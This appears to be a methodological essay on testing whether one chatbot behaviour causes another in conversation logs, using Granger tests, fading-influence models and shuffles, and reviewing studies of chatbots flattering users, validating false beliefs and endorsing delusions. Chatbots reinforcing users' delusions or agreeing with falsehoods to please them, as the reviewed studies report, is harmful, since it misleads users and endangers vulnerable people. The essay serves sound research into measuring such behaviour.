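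*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) comes closest to sequence mining. The researchers labelled each step of a programming agent's run with a type of action, such as exploring, locating the fault, writing a fix or running tests. They then counted every sequence of four consecutive actions and compared successful attempts with failed ones. However, the labels describe actions rather than failures, and the count misses a four-step pattern if another action interrupts it. Hard tasks could also produce both unusual sequences and failure, which would confound the comparison. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a study of 9,374 agent runs in which the often-reported correlation between long runs and failure reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

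*DeepEdu-F* (2026) looks at which failures follow which across tasks, rather than within a conversation. An agent failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81%) had at least one similar failure later in the series. The paper treats this as evidence that errors recur even though the agent adapts in between. But if the failures fall into separate kinds, every failure except the last of its kind has a later match, whatever order the tasks come in. The 81% would then measure how few kinds of failure there were.

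### Association first, direction second

The best example for a study of chatbot behaviours to follow comes from medicine. In *Temporal disease trajectories condensed from population-wide registry data covering 6.2 million patients*, Jensen, Moseley and colleagues (2014) searched 14.9 years of Danish hospital records for diseases that tend to follow one another. They tested whether two diagnoses were associated before testing whether one usually came first.

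To test for association, they took every hospital contact with a first diagnosis, D1, and matched it with random contacts from the same week, by patients of the same sex and age group and in the same type of care (admission, outpatient or emergency). They then compared how often a second diagnosis, D2, followed within five years. Of 823,606 pairs, 62,821 occurred often enough and had a significantly raised risk after a Bonferroni correction. Without matching on age, sex and type of care, the number would have been 81,058. So more than a fifth of the apparent associations depended on three common causes that the hospitals had recorded.

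The second test used only patients with both diagnoses. Jensen and colleagues counted how many received D1 first, how many D2 first and how many both at once, then tested whether either order made up significantly more than half of the total. Only 4,014 pairs passed, about 6% of the associated ones. They joined pairs that shared a diagnosis into chains and counted the patients who followed each chain in full, a number that can't be worked out from a table of pairs. This produced 1,171 chains of four diagnoses with at least 20 patients each. They then checked the chains against common disease pairs from a different population, in Stockholm. The chains contained 48% of the pairs they could have contained, four times as many as expected by chance.

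Even so, Jensen and colleagues doubt that the order always reflects cause. Many chains pass through chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease common in smokers. They suggest that COPD may be a proxy for smoking or poor general health. They also think that most of these patients already had COPD at the start of the chain, and that doctors diagnosed it only after the patients came to hospital for something else. The order of diagnoses would then differ from the order in which the diseases began.

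For chatbot behaviours, the analyst would first match each flattering turn with a turn from another conversation with the same model, on a similar topic and at the same position. The analyst would then compare how often validation appears within the next few assistant turns. Position takes the place of age here, and matching on it controls for how late a turn comes in the conversation at this step. If validation followed 20% of the flattering turns and 10% of the matched ones, the relative risk would be 2. The analyst would then correct for testing all 756 ordered pairs.

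For the second step, the analyst would take the conversations that contain both behaviours and count which came first. Copying the comparison with one half would be a mistake, because the more common behaviour usually appears first even when the two are unconnected. The association test would normally exclude such a pair before this step. But if excitable users prompt more of both behaviours, the pair passes the first test because of the common cause and the second because flattery is more common, so the result looks like a cascade. Comparing the count with within-conversation shuffles avoids this particular error.

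The Danish study's treatment of ties doesn't carry over to chat logs either. When two diagnoses from a chain appeared in the same hospital contact, Jensen and colleagues counted them as following the chain's order. That rule would count every reply that both flatters and validates as a case of flattery leading to validation.

The analyst would then join the surviving pairs into chains and count the conversations that contain each chain in order, using only conversations from users who were not included in the search. It would also be sensible to check the order separately for different models and kinds of user before pooling them. A later study of Danish heart patients, *Temporal patterns of multi-morbidity in 570157 ischemic heart disease patients*, found that the order of heart attack and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, varied between groups of patients. If flattery came first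 in one model's conversations and validation came first in another's, the pooled log could show no order.

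## Does the earlier behaviour help to predict the later one?

Validation can follow flattery in a log just because validation tends to repeat, as when an assistant does both in one turn and validates again in the next. Counts of pairs and patterns don't separate this repetition from an effect of the flattery. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger published a test that does. It compares two predictions of validation, one based only on past validation and one that also uses past flattery. If the second is more accurate, flattery "Granger-causes" validation.

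Granger was interested in quantities such as prices, so he measured accuracy by the variance of the prediction error:

var(Vₜ − prediction from the whole past) < var(Vₜ − prediction from the past without A)

According to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019), the definition rests on the principles that a cause comes before its effect and that it carries information about the effect that is not available elsewhere. The second principle is harder to meet, because "elsewhere" includes everything the analyst failed to record. For this reason, Elvira (2026) warns in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that the name "Granger causality" can mislead. The test finds predictive relations among the measured signals, which may differ from the causal relations among the mechanisms behind them.

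Granger causality also applies to yes-or-no labels, even though they have no useful error variance. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the most general version, which compares two probability distributions. A does not Granger-cause V if the chance of each possible next value of V is the same with and without knowledge of A's past.

### The test on yes-or-no labels

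Let t count assistant turns only, and let Vₜ be 1 if assistant turn t contains validation and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, models the logarithm of the odds. The analyst fits it twice:

without A: log-odds(Vₜ) = α + γ₁Vₜ₋₁ + … + γₚVₜ₋ₚ

with A: log-odds(Vₜ) = α + γ₁Vₜ₋₁ + … + γₚVₜ₋ₚ + δ₁Aₜ₋₁ + … + δₚAₜ₋ₚ

Here α sets the base rate, the γs measure how strongly V persists, and the δs measure what A's past adds to the prediction. The model uses the previous p assistant turns.

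The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the labels that occurred. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. If A's past adds nothing, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, one for each δ. It would then exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 with p = 1, and 7.81 equally often with p = 3.

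In the invented log of 1,000 pairs, validation followed 15% of flattering turns and 5% of other turns. Suppose that 30 of the 100 flattering turns also contained validation, and that the pairs divide like this:

| First turn of the pair | Pairs | V in the next assistant turn | Share with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and validation | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Validation only | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Flattery only | 70 | 3 | 4.3% |
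| Neither | 870 | 33 | 3.8% |

Once we know whether the first turn contained validation, knowing whether it also contained flattery barely helps to predict later validation. The threefold gap came from the 30 turns in which the assistant both flattered and validated. Adding flattery to a model that ignores past validation gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 12.1, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, but adding it to a model that includes past validation gives less than 0.05. Flattery therefore does not Granger-cause validation in this log, even though validation is three times as common after flattery.

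The answer would have been different if fewer flattering turns had also contained validation. If only 6 of the 100 had, earlier validation would account for about 6 of the 15 validations that followed flattering turns, and flattery would still help to predict the rest.

A can also matter at one lag but not at another, as *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) points out. For example, flattery might leave the next assistant turn unchanged but make validation more likely in the turn after that. The likelihood-ratio test covers all p lags at once, so the analyst has to look at the separate δs to see which lags matter.

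### What the test assumes

To conclude that one series causes another because it helps to predict it, an analyst must assume causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every factor that drives both series. In an example Elvira uses, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, but neither of these affects the other. An analyst who records only heart rate and blood pressure may still find that one Granger-causes the other.

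*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) mentions another case, the prices of butter and cheese. Both depend on the price of milk, but cheese takes longer to make, so a rise in the price of milk affects the price of butter first. The price of butter then helps to predict the price of cheese. The paper also shows that if A Granger-causes V and V does not Granger-cause A, a hidden cause can be responsible only if it affects A sooner than V. It therefore recommends rejecting any pair in which the influence seems to run both ways, although this also discards some real effects. For chatbots this is only modest protection, because a hidden cause can have the required delay. For example, a user's excitement may bring praise at once and false agreement a few turns later.

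An unrecorded link in the middle of a chain causes a milder error. If A changes the user's reply and the reply changes V, a model without the user's turns will show A Granger-causing V directly. As Elvira notes of such chains, the causal effect is real, but it is indirect. If the analyst adds labels for the user's turns, A's contribution may vanish, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that there is no cascade when there is one through the user. It is therefore better to fit the model both with and without the user's turns.

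The test also assumes a stable process, in which the same relationships hold throughout. Conversations that get warmer or more argumentative as they go on don't meet this assumption. Whether a gradual rise in V causes an error can depend on how the analyst represents A's past. In the earlier example of lateness, V's chances rose from 10% to 40% over four assistant turns, and A could fall on any of them. V occurs in 30% of the turns straight after an A and in 30% of the other turns from the second onwards, so a test with one lag correctly finds that A doesn't help to predict V. But if the analyst uses "any A so far" as the predictor, V occurs in 33% of the turns with an earlier A and in 20% of the others, because turns with an earlier A tend to come later in the conversation. Adding the turn's position to both models removes this error.

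Finally, the analyst needs the right number of lags, p, and accurate measurements. If p is too small, the model leaves out delayed effects, and V's own persistence may be wrongly attributed to A. Labelling errors can have a similar result, because other information improves the prediction more when V's past is recorded inaccurately.

### Pooling many conversations

A typical conversation, with about seven assistant turns in the logs of Moore and colleagues, is far too short for a test of its own. Analysts have to pool many conversations, which makes the data a panel, a collection of short series from separate units. With c for the conversation and one lag, the model becomes:

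log-odds(V in turn t of conversation c) = α(c) + γVₜ₋₁ + δAₜ₋₁

α(c) matters because it lets each conversation have its own base rate. Suppose an analyst instead uses one α for all conversations. In an invented log, 10% of conversations are about a user's pet theory, and the assistant validates something in half of its turns there. In the other 90%, it validates something in 1% of its turns. All conversations are the same length, and the turns within each are independent, so no turn influences any other. Yet in the pooled log, validation follows 43% of validating turns and 3.6% of other turns, an odds ratio of about 20.

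Including V's past does not remove the bias in the estimate for A either. Suppose flattery occurs in 80% of assistant turns in the conversations about pet theories and 20% of turns elsewhere, again independently. Among turns that don't immediately follow validation, validation occurs in 10% of those that follow flattery and 1.7% of those that don't. Flattery predicts validation because it is further evidence of the kind of conversation.

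There are two common ways to estimate α(c). The first fits a separate value to each conversation. Conversations in which V always or never occurs then add nothing to the analysis, because they contain no information on what makes V more likely from one turn to the next. The second treats the values as draws from a bell curve and estimates its centre and width. Both methods account for a common cause that stays constant throughout a conversation, but if the topic changes halfway, a single α(c) no longer describes the conversation.

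### Influence that fades

With a separate coefficient for each lag, the model needs ten δs to cover ten earlier assistant turns, and most of their estimates will be imprecise. The model needs fewer parameters if we assume that each event adds an effect that fades at a steady rate.

This is the idea of a Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. It describes events in continuous time, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. For flattery and validation, the rate at which V occurs at time s would be:

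rate of V = μ + sum over earlier Vs of a × e^(−λ × time since) + sum over earlier As of b × e^(−λ × time since)

The constant μ is the rate without any influence from earlier behaviours. Each earlier V raises the rate by a, each earlier A raises it by b, and both effects shrink exponentially.

Under the definition of Granger causality in *Fast Estimation of Causal Interactions using Wold Processes* (2018), one event process is independent of another if its rate is the same whether one knows only its own history or the histories of both. In that paper's model, as in the formula above, A Granger-causes V only if the weight on A's events is not zero. An analyst can therefore test for Granger causality by testing whether that weight, b, is zero. For a Hawkes model to be stable, each event must trigger fewer than one further event on average. Otherwise, the number of events would grow without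 limit.

Minutes are a poor unit for a chatbot conversation, because a user may go to lunch and return to exactly the same context. A version for chat logs lets the influence fade with each turn. A running total z starts at zero and changes with each turn:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here uₜ is 1 if the preceding turn contained the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The model adds β × zₜ to the log-odds of V. Two numbers, the strength β and the decay rate λ, replace the ten δs. The influence halves every ln 2 / λ turns, which is its half-life.

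The drawback is that the curve has a fixed shape. It can only fall, so it can't fit an effect that is absent in the next turn and strong in the third.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy expresses the same comparison in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability of what happened next:

T(A → V) = average of log₂ [P(Vₜ | past of V and of A) / P(Vₜ | past of V)]

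A transfer entropy of zero means that A's past doesn't help the prediction. For the logistic models, dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by twice the number of predictions gives an estimate of the transfer entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An analyst with a very large log needs both numbers, because the statistic grows with the amount of data, while transfer entropy measures how much each prediction improves.

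A language model can estimate transfer entropy from text without behaviour labels. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model, to calculate how probable each person's message was given the conversation so far. They then repeated the calculation while blocking the model's attention from that message to the other speaker's recent messages. The drop in log-probability is their semantic transfer entropy. They blocked attention instead of deleting the messages because deleting them would also have changed how the model represents everything written afterwards.

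In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the persuader's messages improved the prediction of the other person's by 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word). The other person's messages improved the prediction of the persuader's by 0.05 bits. In 133 counselling sessions, the therapist's messages improved the prediction of the client's more in poor sessions (1.62) than in good ones (0.76). Goodall and colleagues attribute this difference to the therapist steering the client in the poor sessions.

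These numbers measure predictability, not persuasion. The flow to the other person was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not imply the stories were ineffective. A story about the persuader helps little in predicting what the listener will write next, but it may still affect whether the listener donates.

They list three conditions for interpreting their measure causally, the same as for Granger causality. The process must be stationary, which conversations that change topic may not be. There must be no hidden factor, such as a shared context or the speakers' backgrounds, driving both people's language. And the language model must capture the relevant dependencies. If these conditions are in doubt, they recommend describing the result only as directed predictive coupling.

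The method measures how much one speaker's words predict another's, whatever the words are about, so it would need an extra step to study flattery and validation. An analyst could block attention to only the flattering turns and see whether validating replies become less probable. The condition that there is no hidden factor would still apply.

Transfer entropy and Hawkes methods require long sequences or many repeated events, according to *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes an alternative that works on a single pair of sequences. It takes the probability a language model assigns to sequence X followed by Y given X, compares that with the reverse, and picks the likelier direction. But the method assumes that one sequence directly causes the other, so it would still choose a direction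 if a common cause produced both.

### Delusions in 390,447 messages

Mehta and colleagues fitted a model of fading influence to 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. These are essentially the logs that Moore and colleagues coded, but the model uses only the labels for endorsing a delusion, which means expressing apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, excluding jokes and fiction. The researchers write that an experiment would have provided better evidence, but that inducing delusions in people would be highly unethical.

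Their question was whether users and chatbots amplify each other's delusions or whether chatbots only echo them. They distinguished four pathways. A chatbot's endorsement may lead to one by the user (reinforcement), a user's to one by the chatbot (mirroring), a user's to a later one by the same user (entrenchment), and a chatbot's to a later one by the chatbot (self-consistency). Each speaker has an equation:

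log-odds(user endorses) = α(user) + β₁ × z(chatbot → user) + β₂ × z(user → user)

log-odds(chatbot endorses) = α(chatbot) + β₃ × z(user → chatbot) + β₄ × z(chatbot → chatbot)

Each z follows the fading rule above, with its own decay rate. For a speaker's influence on themselves, u is 1 if their previous message endorsed a delusion. For influence between speakers, u is the number of endorsing messages the other party has sent since the speaker's previous message. Decay advances once with each message from the speaker whose behaviour the model is predicting, and all the totals reset to zero when a new conversation begins. The αs and βs vary between participants, following bell curves. The decay rates are the same for everyone.

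To test for reinforcement, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The full model fitted better (χ² = 2,988.49, 3 degrees of freedom). The 3 degrees of freedom correspond to the pathway's average strength, its variation between participants and its decay rate. The first two columns of numbers below give the published estimates for the two pathways between speakers and for the chatbot's influence on itself. The other columns are calculated from these.

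| Pathway | β | Half-life in turns | Added log-odds at the first turn | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot → user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot → chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.6 |

The βs alone exaggerate the differences, because in the model an influence fades once before it has any effect. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, only 22% of the user's influence is left by the time the chatbot replies, which reduces the β of 5.68 to an effect of 1.26. The user's β is four and a half times the β for the chatbot's influence on its own messages, but the user's effect on the next chatbot message is only a third larger.

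The users' influence on chatbots and the chatbots' influence on users both have half-lives of less than one turn, so the difference in how long they last is smaller than the abstract suggests when it calls the first strong but short-lived and the second longer-lasting. At the second turn, the user's message still adds more to the chatbot's log-odds (0.28) than the chatbot's message adds to the user's (0.23). The chatbot's effect is larger only from the third turn, and by then both effects are below 0.1.

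### One pathway by hand

The chatbot's influence on itself is different because it accumulates. Suppose, leaving the user aside, that a chatbot endorses a delusion in its first two messages but not in the next three. The influence has a half-life of 2.52 turns, so 76% of it remains after each turn.

| Before chatbot message | Calculation of z | z | 1.25 × z | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
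| 2 | 0.76 × (0 + 1) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.76 × (0.76 + 1) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 × (1.34 + 0) | 1.02 | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.76 × (1.02 + 0) | 0.77 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.76 × (0.77 + 0) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 2.1 |

If the chatbot would otherwise have endorsed a delusion in 10% of its messages, the chance rises to 22% for the second message and 37% for the third, then falls to about 19% by the sixth. Endorsing a delusion in every message would eventually multiply the chatbot's odds of endorsing one by about 50, compared with about 5 if the user did so.

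Mehta and colleagues calculated how much each pathway contributed at every message in the real logs:

| Pathway | Average added log-odds | Messages with odds raised at least 1.65 times | Messages with odds raised at least 7.39 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot → user | 0.38 | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| User → user | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| User → chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| Chatbot → chatbot | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% |

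The chatbot's influence on itself is by far the largest, and its interval of 0.77 to 1.40 lies above the other three. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot as a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. They conclude that tests of chatbots, which usually check whether a model avoids a harmful reply, should also check whether it can recover after giving one.

Part of the gap comes from how often chatbots endorsed delusions in these logs, because a pathway's average contribution depends on the behaviour's base rate as well as on β and the half-life. Chatbots endorsed delusions in about 29% of their messages, while Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. With the same β and half-life but the users' rate, the chatbot's average contribution to its own log-odds would be about 0.6, still the largest of the four but by a much smaller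 margin.

### Self-influence or a persistent topic?

The chi-squared value leaves no real doubt that the chatbot's past improves predictions of the user's messages in these logs. But it is a poor measure of how much, because with nearly 400,000 messages even a small improvement produces an enormous test statistic. If about half of the messages came from users, the average gain is roughly 0.011 bits per user message. The uncertainty about an event with a 15.5% chance is 0.62 bits, so the chatbot's past removes about 2% of it. This small average gain doesn't rule out serious harm to some users, because the effect could be large in a few conversations.

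Whether this reflects influence depends on which differences in base rate the αs account for. In the equations in the paper's appendix, the αs and βs vary between participants but not between conversations, so a user who talks about computer code in one conversation and about the chatbot's awakening in another has a single base rate for both. Since every z returns to zero at the start of a conversation, the model can account for a conversation that is full of delusions from beginning to end only through the influence of earlier messages.

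This is the same error as in the pooled log of pet theories, where independent turns produced an odds ratio of about 20. The model estimates that the chatbot's influence on itself is a factor of 2.6 at the first turn, much less than a mixture of topics alone can produce, so an unrecorded topic could explain some or all of it. Topics could also inflate the estimated influence between speakers, because the other party's last message gives further evidence of the topic.

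The half-life is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If a topic lasted for a whole conversation, old messages would be nearly as informative as recent ones, so the half-life should be long. The estimate of 2.52 turns suggests something that changes every few messages. It could be the chatbot's own words, but it could also be a subject that comes and goes, or a role-play that the user starts and stops.

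The equations also have no term for position in the conversation. The totals start at zero and tend to build up, so they are usually higher later on. If delusions became more common over time for some other reason, part of that rise would look like accumulated influence, as with "any A so far" in the lateness example.

Mehta and colleagues also report that the chatbot's self-influence remained correlated with its own earlier values across 17 chatbot messages, compared with 4 for users' influence on chatbots. This adds little because each value is a fading sum of past endorsements, so a longer half-life makes successive values more alike by construction. A persistent topic would also make them more alike.

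The earlier experiments with planted errors support the idea that a chatbot's replies have some influence on its later ones, while the replays by Li and colleagues suggest that many individual replies have little effect. Neither concerned delusions, so the logs make a self-reinforcing cycle plausible but don't establish how strong it is.

The researchers acknowledge much of this. They use "influence" to mean only statistical dependence over time, and they warn that hidden causes and a wrongly specified model could distort their estimates. Their 19 participants had severe experiences and chose to share their logs, so the results may not apply to other users. The model does not account for labelling errors. The labels describe what a message contains, not what its writer believes, and the study did not examine what happens when a chatbot refuses or corrects a delusion. The researchers are less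 careful in parts of the discussion, where they call the chatbot's tendency to agree with itself "substantially more influential" than the other pathways without repeating that they mean statistical dependence. On the project's website, they say only that the results are "consistent with feedback loops".

Anyone could check the main objection by refitting the model with a separate base rate for each conversation. This requires only the yes-or-no labels and the conversation boundaries, and Mehta and colleagues say that their released event data contain the labels needed to reproduce their analysis. If the chatbot's β fell sharply, much of the apparent self-influence would have come from differences between conversations.

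### From one behaviour to two

The study follows one behaviour across two speakers, whereas a cascade from flattery to validation involves two behaviours of one speaker. Its results therefore don't show whether flattery leads to validation. The model would extend easily, though, because Moore and colleagues labelled affirmation and the endorsement of delusions separately. The chatbot would have an equation for each behaviour:

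log-odds(Vₜ) = α + β₁ × z(V → V) + β₂ × z(A → V) + β₃ × z(user → V)

log-odds(Aₜ) = α′ + β₄ × z(A → A) + β₅ × z(V → A) + β₆ × z(user → A)

The αs should vary by conversation as well as by participant, and both equations should include position. The z for the user would record whether the user had just stated a false belief. The analyst would then remove β₂ and see how much worse the model predicted validation, and do the same with β₅ to test the reverse direction.

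These logs would be a poor first choice because affirmation was so common in them that the model would have few stretches without it for comparison. A label restricted to exaggerated praise would be rarer and closer to A. Replies that both flatter and validate would also need care, because the model uses only earlier turns. It treats such a reply as the start of both behaviours, even if the praise comes before the false claim.

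The analyst should also fit the equation for V without the user's term. If flattery predicts validation only when that term is absent, the flattery may be changing what users write, which would be a cascade through the user. But the same result would appear if an excited user drew praise first and stated the false belief afterwards, because the user's message would again contain all the information about validation that the flattery provides.

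## When does a common cause produce the same order?

A common cause can look like a cascade even if it stays the same throughout each conversation. In an invented log, half of the conversations have a hidden trait, such as a user who plainly hopes for admiration. In these conversations, flattery (A) and validation of a false belief (V) each have a 40% chance of appearing in any assistant turn, compared with 5% in the other half. Turns within a conversation are independent, so A never affects V.

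V still follows A far more often than it follows other turns. Of the turns with flattery, 40/45, or 89%, come from conversations with the trait. The chance of V in the next assistant turn is therefore

0.89 × 40% + 0.11 × 5% = 36%

Only 39% of the turns without flattery come from conversations with the trait, so validation follows 19% of them. Preventing the flattery would not prevent any of the validation.

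Controlling for V in the previous turn, as a Granger test does, doesn't remove the gap:

| Previous assistant turn | V next, if that turn had flattery | V next, if it had none |
|---|---|---|
| With validation | 39% | 34% |
| Without validation | 34% | 15% |
| All turns | 36% | 19% |

If a turn has no validation, flattery in that turn more than doubles the chance of validation in the next. Flattery adds little when the turn already has validation, because the validation itself indicates the trait. In 1,000 pairs of consecutive turns, the likelihood-ratio statistic would average about 20, against a critical value of 3.84, so a one-lag test would indicate an influence that doesn't exist.

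Controlling for more of V's past turns only slowly reduces how well flattery predicts V. If none of the last three turns had V, the chance of V in the next turn is 28% when the latest turn had flattery and 10% when it didn't. After ten turns without V, the chances are still 8% and 5%.

### What the shuffle removes

One clear sign of a constant trait is that the association is equally strong in both directions. In this log, A follows 36% of V turns and 19% of other turns, and V follows A turns and other turns at the same rates. The percentages match because the two behaviours are equally common. If one were rarer, the percentages would differ, but the odds ratio (about 2.5 here) would still be the same in both directions.

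The within-conversation shuffle uses this symmetry. Suppose the log has 1,000 conversations of ten assistant turns each, which makes 9,000 consecutive pairs. Multiplying the overall rates of A and V gives an expected 456 pairs with A first and V next, but the log would contain about 731. Logs with the turns shuffled within each conversation would also contain about 731, so the original log shows no excess over them.

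The shuffle works because the turns are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same turns is equally likely. It should move each turn's labels together, because shuffling the A and V labels separately would split up replies that both flatter and validate and count them as sequences.

In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian applied a similar idea to friends who take up the same activity. If friends influence each other, when they start should matter, so shuffling their start times should weaken the correlation between them. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, friends' tagging habits were clearly correlated, but the tests gave no reason to attribute this to influence.

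### A hidden state that changes

The shuffle no longer keeps the analyst from mistaking a common cause for a cascade once that cause changes during a conversation and affects A sooner than V. In a second invented log, all conversations are alike, but a random half of the user's messages are excited. The assistant flatters in 40% of its replies to excited messages and 5% of its replies to calm ones. The same message affects the chance of validation one reply later, again 40% if the message was excited and 5% if it was calm, perhaps because the user needs another message to get to the doubtful claim. A still has no effect on V.

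A third log is the same as the second, except that the user's mood lasts longer, staying the same from one message to the next four times out of five. The table gives the expected results for all three logs, with 1,000 conversations of ten assistant turns each.

| | Constant trait | Mood changes at random | Mood tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| V after A, and after other turns | 36%, 19% | 36%, 19% | 36%, 19% |
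| A after V, and after other turns | 36%, 19% | 23%, 23% | 27%, 21% |
| Pairs with A, then V | 731 | 731 | 731 |
| Pairs with V, then A | 731 | 456 | 555 |
| Pairs with A, then V, after shuffling | 731 | 483 | 534 |

Many analysts would conclude from the second log that flattery leads to validation, because V follows A far more often than it does after shuffling, while A doesn't follow V unusually often. A Granger test with any number of lags would give the same result, because V's own past reflects only older messages and carries no information about the latest one. The third log looks like a cascade on top of a common cause, although it contains no cascade either.

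Even a trait that never changes can make the shuffle test unreliable if its effects appear at different stages of the conversation, because the turns are then not exchangeable. For example, the user with the get-rich scheme receives praise at once and a false endorsement only later.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists have dealt with the same problem in employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because some people were always more likely to lose work. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first effect true state dependence and the second, which comes from unmeasured differences between people (heterogeneity), spurious state dependence.

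The distinction matters for policy much as it does for chatbot training. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that briefly reducing unemployment would also lower it in the long run, because fewer people would lose the benefits of work experience. If past unemployment has no effect of its own, as other economists assumed, there is no such long-run benefit.

Heckman explains the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens.

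| What happens to the urns | Equivalent in a chat log |
|---|---|
| People have different urns, which never change | A constant trait |
| All urns start the same, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls | A cascade |
| All urns start the same, and after each draw someone replaces some of the balls at random, whatever the colour drawn | A hidden state that changes |

In the last case, earlier draws help to predict later ones, but they help less as the contents change. Mehta and colleagues interpreted this same pattern as a fading influence of a chatbot's messages on its later ones.

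The error in the pooled log of pet theories is an instance of a general result of Heckman's. If a model has no separate base rate for each person, the differences between people end up in its error term, which is then correlated with past events. The same algebra applies to differences between conversations. Heckman adds that the error also biases other estimates. In his example, overestimating the effect of past work leads the analyst to underestimate how much having children reduces employment.

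The problem can be large in practice. In Heckman's data on married women, methods that handled heterogeneity badly "dramatically overstate" the effect of past employment. With better methods, past employment still had an effect for women beyond their childbearing years, but only a weak one for younger women. The unmeasured factors also changed over time, as in the last urn, so giving each woman a constant base rate would not have fully accounted for them.

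Heckman could separate the two explanations because he modelled how the unmeasured factors change, and he warns that a wrong model of them gives a wrong estimate of the effect of the past. An analyst of chat logs would need a similar model of moods, topics and personas, and would usually have only about seven assistant turns per conversation to fit it to. Total counts of the behaviours would be even less useful. Early researchers tried to use accident counts to find out whether one accident made another more likely, but Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman showed in 1951 that this requires each person's accident history.

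### Influence between friends

Social scientists face the same difficulty when friends behave alike. If Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows, Joey may have inspired Ian (contagion), or a shared love of thrills may have both made them friends (homophily) and led each of them to jump. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation alone can't generally separate these explanations if the shared trait is unrecorded.

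They argue that Joey's past behaviour helps to predict Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his traits. Because the two are friends, Joey's traits are a clue to Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past still helps when the prediction also uses Ian's own past, and when all the relationships are assumed to be linear.

The result applies to chatbots in a simpler form. A and V occur in the same conversation, so they share its hidden state directly, without the step through friendship. The causal graph is then A ← X → V, where X is the unrecorded hidden state.

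This is consistent with the success of the shuffle with a constant trait, because Shalizi and Thomas allow a trait's effect on behaviour to change over time, whereas the shuffle works only if the effect is the same in every turn. An analyst who assumes constant effects can therefore get an answer, but can't fully check that assumption from the log.

They also tested the argument that a difference between the two directions reveals influence. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had used this argument in a 2007 study of obesity among friends. If one person names another as a friend but isn't named in return, influence should run mainly from the named friend to the person who named them. A shared environment, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both equally.

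Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. People tended to befriend others with a similar trait and to name friends whose trait was near the average, and the trait affected how their behaviour changed. The estimated effects still differed by direction, and the difference was in the same direction in about 77% of 5,000 simulations, where 50% would indicate no bias. Chatbot logs can also show a difference in direction without a cascade, as in the second and third logs, where it comes from the timing of a common cause.

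*Ruling out latent homophily in social networks* proposes a test to limit what hidden traits can explain. The test is modelled on the Bell inequalities, which physicists use to rule out certain hidden explanations of correlated measurements. Comparing directions in chat logs works similarly, since a reliable difference rules out a trait with constant effects but not other hidden causes.

### Common causes in real chatbots

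Training a model to be warm is the best-tested candidate for a common cause. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same factual and medical questions.

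Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. It raised errors by 11 points when the user stated a false belief and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase on any of the four sets of questions (4.9 to 8.6 points).

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any further training would have had the same effect. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. The team's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had tested only two cold models and reported a figure of around 90%.

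This is strong evidence for a common cause. Each question was a single user message, so no earlier flattering turn could have led to the false agreement. A cascade within the reply is still possible, since opening with sympathy might make a warm model less likely to disagree afterwards. In the paper's illustration, the model first says it is sorry that the user feels down and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

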